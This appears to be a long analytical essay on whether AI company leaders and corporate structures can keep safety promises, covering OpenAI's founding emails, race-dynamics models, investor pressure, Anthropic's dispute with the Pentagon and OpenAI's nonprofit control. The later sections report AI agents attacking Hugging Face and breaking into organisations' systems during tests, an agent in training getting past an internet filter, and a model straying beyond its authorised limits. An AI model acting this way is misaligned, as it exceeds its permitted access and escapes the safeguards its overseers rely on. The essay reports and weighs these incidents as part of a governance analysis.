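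Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's prediction that Musk would keep absolute control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They expected him to change his mind as AGI came within reach, and weren't accusing him of lying. Musk had apparently argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought it foolish to respond with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

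They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the negotiation either. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their question to him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

A sceptic can point out that everyone in this exchange was bargaining for control, and that calling a rival a would-be dictator can help in such a negotiation. OpenAI also had a motive to publish the emails. Its timeline, published while it was fighting Musk in court, says that he demanded majority equity and absolute control and that the others refused (OpenAI, 2024). Still, publishing the doubts about Altman did not help OpenAI. The emails show that the founders took the danger of one-person rule seriously when few outsiders were thinking about it, and that the people who knew these leaders best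 did not take their good intentions on trust.

Acts against a leader's own interests should settle whether that leader is committed to the common good, but most of the examples turn out to involve little sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In January he also said people had warned him that disagreeing publicly with the US government would hurt the company, but that its value had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. That may show that honesty is good for business, but if so, Anthropic didn't give up much by disagreeing.

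The same difficulty affects Amodei's September proposal that the industry slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he made it. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some people saw the proposal as a marketing ploy and others as far too weak for the danger, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported it. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the policy more practical, but it also makes his support for it weaker evidence of his character. He also decided to give outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not rivals did the same. This is better evidence, because the evaluators might find something embarrassing.

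In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted to slow it. He attributes the change to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Those are good reasons, but a leader who follows his company's interests can look for years like one who updates on evidence, until the evidence and those interests favor different decisions.

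### Parfit's Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

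Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that the middle-aged man has no power to release her, because she made her promise to someone else. This case is harder than that of Ulysses and the Sirens, because Ulysses would thank his crew an hour later, whereas the Russian may believe for the rest of his life that the young socialist was a fool. His wife can't be sure whether he has lost his ideals or learned something, and a board faces the same uncertainty when its founder wants to change an old promise.

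Sutskever and Brockman's email describes the same problem in a company, except that they were predicting someone else's later self. A founder's promise to the public should probably serve neither his earlier nor his later self. The wife made her promise to her husband, so it matters whether she owes it to his younger or older self. An AI project makes its promise to everyone it affects, and people can't normally release themselves from a promise by changing their minds, however thoughtfully. If the older founder has learned something, he should have to convince people he cannot dismiss, who represent those he made the promise to.

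Altman's April principles include "adaptability", which lets OpenAI change its principles as it learns more, provided it is transparent about when, how and why. He gives the example of trading some of people's empowerment for more resilience against AI's dangers. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Each leader leaves the decision to his own later judgment, and the public would find out what he decided.

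### Who ends up in charge and what they tell themselves

The people who lead AI projects are self-selected, since someone who thought it wrong to build superintelligence would not start a company to do it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show why this is a problem even among people with good motives. Suppose twenty people could build a harmful system, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one sincerely but mistakenly goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Among those who do go ahead, selection is likely to favour speed, because cautious founders can fall behind and lose their influence.

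Those who do build AI usually say that someone worse would otherwise win. OpenAI's founders worried about Google in 2015, and Amodei worries partly about authoritarian governments. He wrote in January that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this amounts to a commitment to racing. Anyone can use the argument, including the next founder who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and each new project started for this reason adds another competitor to the race.

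The argument can still be correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that the existing projects would launch with a 20% risk of disaster, while a more careful founder would launch with a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of launching first. If she joins, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. But another competitor makes everyone hurry, and if that raises all the risks by more than about 18% in relative terms, she has made things worse. If she overrates her own carefulness and her true risk is 18%, a relative increase of only 3% cancels the benefit. The argument therefore depends heavily on how accurately a founder judges her own carefulness, which she is poorly placed to do.

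Amodei calls his reply the "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a careful company lowers its rivals' risks as well as its own. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Following the theory therefore means doing what an ambitious chief executive would want to do anyway. That doesn't make the theory false, but it is a reason to want better evidence than his own account of how competitors reacted.

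Soares made the same complaint about OpenAI's policy of releasing systems gradually so that society can learn from them. He thought it looked like a rationalization for continuing the fun work of making AI more capable. Altman still counts the policy among the most important things OpenAI has figured out. Here too, a belief that is convenient should be checked, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

### What power and time do to people

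Experiments give mixed support to the saying that power corrupts. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. The students then drew an E on their foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12% of those who recalled being under someone's power. The result became famous, but the *Many Labs 3* project (2016) repeated another experiment from the same paper with around 3,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

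Research on wealth has also produced conflicting results. In 2012, Paul Piff and colleagues reported two field studies in which drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Minah Jung and colleagues repeated both studies in 2023 and found no such pattern. James Andreoni and colleagues (2021) put envelopes containing money through the wrong letterboxes in a Dutch city, and rich households returned them more often than poor ones. The difference seemed to come from the pressures of poverty, and once the researchers accounted for those, the two groups looked about equally selfish.

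*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, 2015) reports a more relevant experiment, in which leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers and could earn more by shrinking the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more options. In a second study with 240 participants, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) had a more hopeful result. They made students feel powerful, then let them each take up to 10 points from a shared pool. Students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points and those who cared a lot took about 5.5, which suggests that power brings out differences people already had.

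The conditions in this research are very different from those of running an AI project. A student who spends five minutes remembering being a team captain has no staff who depend on her approval and no fortune to defend. The small experiments that replicate poorly are weak evidence that power reliably corrupts people, but they also don't show that people can hold power for decades without being corrupted.

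There is even less data on committed altruists. In *Empirical Data on Value Drift* (2018), the charity founder Joey Savoie looked at 38 people he knew who had been active about five years earlier in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. A little under half of the 16 most committed had drifted away, as had nearly two-thirds of the other 22. Across both groups, the loss was about 15% a year. At that rate, a commitment would have only a 20% chance of lasting a decade. The sample is small, one person did the classifying, and some of the people who left may have kept their values but moved to a different social circle. Founders also have stronger reasons to stay than volunteers do, since their work, wealth and reputation all depend on the mission.

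But that makes drift in a founder harder to see. Savoie could count people who left, whereas a founder whose values change will probably stay in the same job and keep using the same words.

### How careful people can run a reckless company

Even if every leader and employee kept their values, the company might not act on them. Suppose that launching a new model early carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, while waiting carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy. For a company that considers only its finances, extinction and bankruptcy are equally bad because its shares are worth nothing either way, so launching early looks half as risky as waiting.

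A company could launch an AI system even if every employee would prefer to wait and nobody intends or plans any harm. People who worry most about extinction often refuse to apply for jobs there. An engineer stays quiet because she expects that, if she objected alone, the company would replace her and launch anyway. Colleagues who would have supported her stay quiet too. If managers share information only with those who need it, each team may be unaware of the whole risk. Other employees know the risk but believe that a less responsible company would take their company's place if it went under.

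Growth also makes it harder for founders' values to last. One OpenAI employee has written that the company roughly doubled in size every year he worked there. After five doublings, the original staff are at most about 3% of the workforce, and newcomers bring the habits of their previous employers. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on fears of extinction. Most of the others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, but their leaving has much the same effect on who remains as mass firings would.

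Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a request from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. The employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Many people inside these companies are worried, and they have concluded that working there doesn't give them the power to slow AI progress.

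### The case for relying on founders

The alternatives to the founders may be worse. The founders were thinking about superintelligence when most executives considered it science fiction. In his January essay, Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and says that those at the forefront of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He ranks the companies fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies that compete in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. A critic might rank them higher, but a professional manager hired to raise the share price would be unlikely to list them at all.

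A founder can also refuse things that a successor could not. Employees who joined because of her may follow her into a costly decision, and investors who backed her expected some eccentricity. The board that picks a successor may care mostly about growth, and he may feel little attachment to a mission he inherited.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast founders change. Suppose a founder has a 90% chance of being committed to the common good today and a 5% chance each year of losing that commitment, while a typical hired successor has a 50% chance of being committed. The founder remains more likely to be committed than the successor for about eleven years. At the 15% yearly loss in Savoie's sample, that period would be less than four years. If superintelligence is close, this favours keeping the founders in place.

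The comparison leaves out what happens when a founder turns out badly. A board can dismiss a bad hired manager, but it may be unable to remove a founder who controls the votes. The independence that let her refuse investors would also let her refuse everyone else. Sutskever and Brockman raised this objection to Musk's terms in 2017.

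## Pressure from rivals, investors and governments

Even a founder whose values don't change runs a company that depends on other people. Rivals may finish their systems first, investors and staff want their shares to rise, and governments can buy the company's systems or ban them. Any of these groups can make the founder's promises harder to keep.

### How a race wears safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

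A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, *µ*, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is small, even a weak team can win by taking more risks.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

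*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. When there are two teams and *µ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If they dislike each other half as much, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to keep the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, capped at 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

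The table gives the average risk of disaster when *µ* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every row, and the teams are safest when they know nothing. Knowledge is dangerous because weak teams may learn that they need to gamble, or the leader may learn that somebody is close behind. But secrecy can also stop teams from trusting each other enough to make an agreement, so Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that it is always best.

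The directions of these results deserve more weight than the numbers. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that the first AI decides everything. Also, with two teams and *µ* = 1, the formula for teams that know only their own capability still gives a one-in-three risk of disaster as enmity approaches zero, even though teams that hardly mind losing should have little reason to hurry.

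Enmity in this sense can come from greed, but a leader who sincerely believes that a rival would misuse superintelligence also has a high *e*. The founders' usual reason for building AI is that someone worse would otherwise win. In the model, that belief raises the risk of disaster whether or not it is true.

According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, Altman recently described the rivalry between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. Such uncertainty seems to be good in the model, but the model's teams always know the true odds, and real companies may not. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, warns companies not to "race your own shadow", meaning to hurry because of a rival they have never checked on. A company in that position would become safer if it learned that its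 rival was far behind. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders also recommends that anyone who joins a race write down beforehand the conditions under which they would stop.

### Investors, suppliers and staff with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, begins with a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They think many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid harming society, but only if those shareholders feel responsible for the harm. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. One shareholder would pay $10,000 to prevent the pollution, and the bidder offers her $100 more than her shares are worth. If her decision has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, refusing is worth only one cent to her, so she sells. Managers who expect such bids may start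 polluting first in order to keep control. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried the usual remedy, which is to protect the board from shareholders. The Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI companies need scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and they have paid for both partly with shares in future profits. The chapter calls the recipients "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

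OpenAI's board came under pressure from employees and investors after it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was a large investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Outside investors were backing out of a deal to buy employees' shares. Altman returned within days. The share sale went ahead three months later and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

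The chapter presents its explanation of why this happened as speculation. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman or have thought that the board was wrong, and one episode isn't enough to distinguish those motives from financial ones. But the board's legal power to dismiss Altman was of little use without people who would work for his successor.

Fear of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He writes that people who broke such agreements stood to lose vested shares worth millions of dollars, and that OpenAI kept the terms secret from current employees. OpenAI withdrew the terms only after they became public. This is one former employee's account, but it describes a serious defect in any plan that relies on staff to warn the public.

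Anthropic's stock market listing has made these incentives much larger. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. A safety delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost a typical employee roughly a million dollars on paper. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, expects investors to pressure the company whenever a safety decision hurts the share price.

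Wealth could also make employees more independent. Those who weren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. Employees also no longer depend on the company to turn their shares into money, a dependence that gave OpenAI's exit agreements their force. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on how much of their wealth employees leave in the company.

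The Harvard chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. This might work for harms that appear quickly. But shares of this kind typically pay out after three years, so they would hardly influence a researcher whose work might contribute to a disaster fifteen years later. Whoever measured safety would also control everybody's pay. The chapter also suggests paying staff in cash instead of shares, and raising the cash by selling bonds that the company needn't repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors want to lend on those terms.

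### Mission drift in other industries

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from its stated purpose. It is less common than the theory suggests. Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) studied lenders that exist to serve the poor. A shift to richer customers should have raised the average loan size, but the industry-wide average did not grow over eleven years. Lenders whose profits rose did tend to make larger loans.

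Hospitals provide a more direct test, because some change from nonprofit to for-profit ownership. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that made this change with similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals made more money, but the study found no difference in death rates or in the share of poor patients. Atul Gupta and colleagues, however, found that when private equity firms bought nursing homes, deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth.

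So a profit motive does not always ruin a mission, and the kind of owner matters. The Harvard chapter describes research on companies owned by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and their missions seem to last better where the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. But no owner in these industries could have gained anything like control of superintelligence, so their record is a better guide to the next few years of AI than to the time when leaders could take that control and would be most tempted to abandon the mission.

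### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first treat those limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

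That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security, and force the company to supply it without restrictions.

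Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" comply. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic went to two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again, more fully, on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of them had already happened. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and the government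 was discussing how to use Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's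 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on department work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government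 in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept a promise here when it had a lot to lose. The $200 million agreement was equal to only about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much greater risk, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. When Amodei refused, he could not have known that a judge would block part of the punishment or that investors would value the company at about $2 trillion in November.

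But the promise was narrower than a commitment to all of humanity, because it protected only Americans from mass surveillance. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, so a more reliable model could remove that objection without anyone breaking a promise. In the NPR story, Sarah Kreps asks how Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, whose software the military uses for targeting, fits with the goal of AI for humanity.

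The dispute also shows how easily a state can punish a company. The government carried out its threat in three days, while Anthropic took a month to win its first ruling and is still in court. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt in that time. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have affected the military's choice of supplier more than its capabilities. If he had successfully used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had to comply despite its objections.

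The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so a firm with a veto over the armed forces would have an alarming amount of power. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to switch. The objection is to punishing the company beyond replacing it as a supplier. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the appeals court's ruling puts any US firm at risk if it refuses a Pentagon demand.

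Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google seem to have had the same worry. They filed a brief in their own names supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Owning shares evidently doesn't make everyone care only about profit.

### Promises the companies dropped

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to research how to align superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the work into its other research, which didn't explain the reported shortfall. The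 promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI's total computing power grew, because the promised amount was fixed, but outsiders couldn't see how the company was allocating that power.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI development amid a global competition for leadership. Google made the change openly, so it did not deceive anybody, but it was free to drop the promises.

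Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to say that the company would stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, if Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause, Semafor and Transformer reported. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Hegseth's ultimatum came the same day, and within three days Anthropic had refused to give up a different promise for the government.

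OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of those requirements is to reduce the risk from any system rated a "Critical" danger, the highest level, before releasing it. According to Saunders, the framework's first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one, but Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to do so without first reducing the risk. In September 2026, the company gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how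 well those refusals work. When Saunders worked there, the chief executive had the final say on release decisions.

Both companies' policies now resemble the race model, in which the leader's safety level rises and falls with its lead. The founders' worry that someone worse would win is an honest argument for this, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret. But each company would judge for itself how large its lead was, and the policy requires the least of it in a close race, when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

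When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. The promise sounds like the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, but he made it in a speech, and the company's written policy still makes an exception for close competition.

### What the restraint of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back several times in 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses delayed its work by a few weeks. Because Hugging Face had already disclosed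 the attack, it is hard to tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done if nobody had noticed.

The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before the pause became public. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage but did not say how large. NPR reports that in the same month the company also delayed its plans to sell shares to the public, though it may have had other reasons.

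OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No outsider had caught the model misbehaving, and OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product. But the company was under some outside pressure, since a US senator had opened an investigation earlier that month into the Hugging Face attack, and another accident would have been very expensive.

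Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. As with OpenAI's pauses, the company was protecting itself as well as the public, because a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and may lose customers.

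Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, before any known harm, because its own tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave up general sales of its best model until 9 June, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards. Mythos itself is still restricted to selected partners. Nobody outside Anthropic forced the decision, but Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the company made it "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". In the race model, a developer loses least by being cautious when it is ahead. A similar delay while a rival was selling an equally good model would be a harder test of the company's commitment.

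### Scoring the promises

These cases are a small sample, and people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Jennifer Wang and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments, which included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers turned these into detailed criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Their average there was 17%, and eleven scored zero.

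A company with excellent security could still score zero if it had published nothing about it. The researchers intended this because they think a promise nobody can check doesn't hold anyone accountable. But the scores measure openness at least as much as good behaviour, and a company that described weak precautions in detail could do well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices in general, not only their promises. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. The two studies ranked different companies first because they measured different things, and both came before the events of 2026.

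Neither study can show how a company behaves when keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice. A company that kept seven promises requiring no sacrifice and broke the only one that did would have kept 87.5% of its promises.

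## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

In 2015 OpenAI's founders placed the project under a charity whose directors could legally overrule anyone who wanted to profit from it, so the founders were not asking the public to rely only on their character. OpenAI restructured in 2019 and again in 2025, and investors gained new rights each time.

### The charity and its Charter

The founders registered OpenAI in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, according to its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015). It had no shareholders, so nobody could profit from a rise in its value, and its directors had to spend its money on its charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years.

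The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore represents people worldwide but is elected only by voters in Delaware, which has about a million residents.

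The 2018 Charter added a promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity toward a careful rival.

But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful, shared its values and was close to AGI, and it left the details to later agreements. The clause also applies only if the other project gets close first. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Leaders who believe that may never think they are behind, so they can keep racing without breaking the promise. OpenAI still publishes the Charter, though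 Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that Altman's April 2026 principles omit the clause.

### The capped-profit company

Researchers and computing power soon cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

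OpenAI's cap on investors' returns resembles Bostrom's windfall clause, except that the ceiling depends on how much each investor put in. OpenAI adopted the cap partly to share the benefits. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also explains that the company didn't want an incentive to capture value "without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company's management, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of everything else, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a May 2025 letter. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) adds that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the board could have built AGI and declined to sell it.

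### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever and the three directors who didn't work for OpenAI. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm hired by the new board later concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dispute to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

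The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not uphold its decision against opposition from the staff, the investors and Microsoft. The episode is an imperfect test of nonprofit control, though, because the directors gave employees almost no explanation. A board that published evidence of a serious danger might have kept the support of more employees.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, where it used to require a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The new rule would not have saved Altman in 2023, since all three non-employee directors voted against him. But a little over a third of the non-employee directors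 can now block a dismissal, unless the nonprofit replaces those directors.

### The terms of 2025

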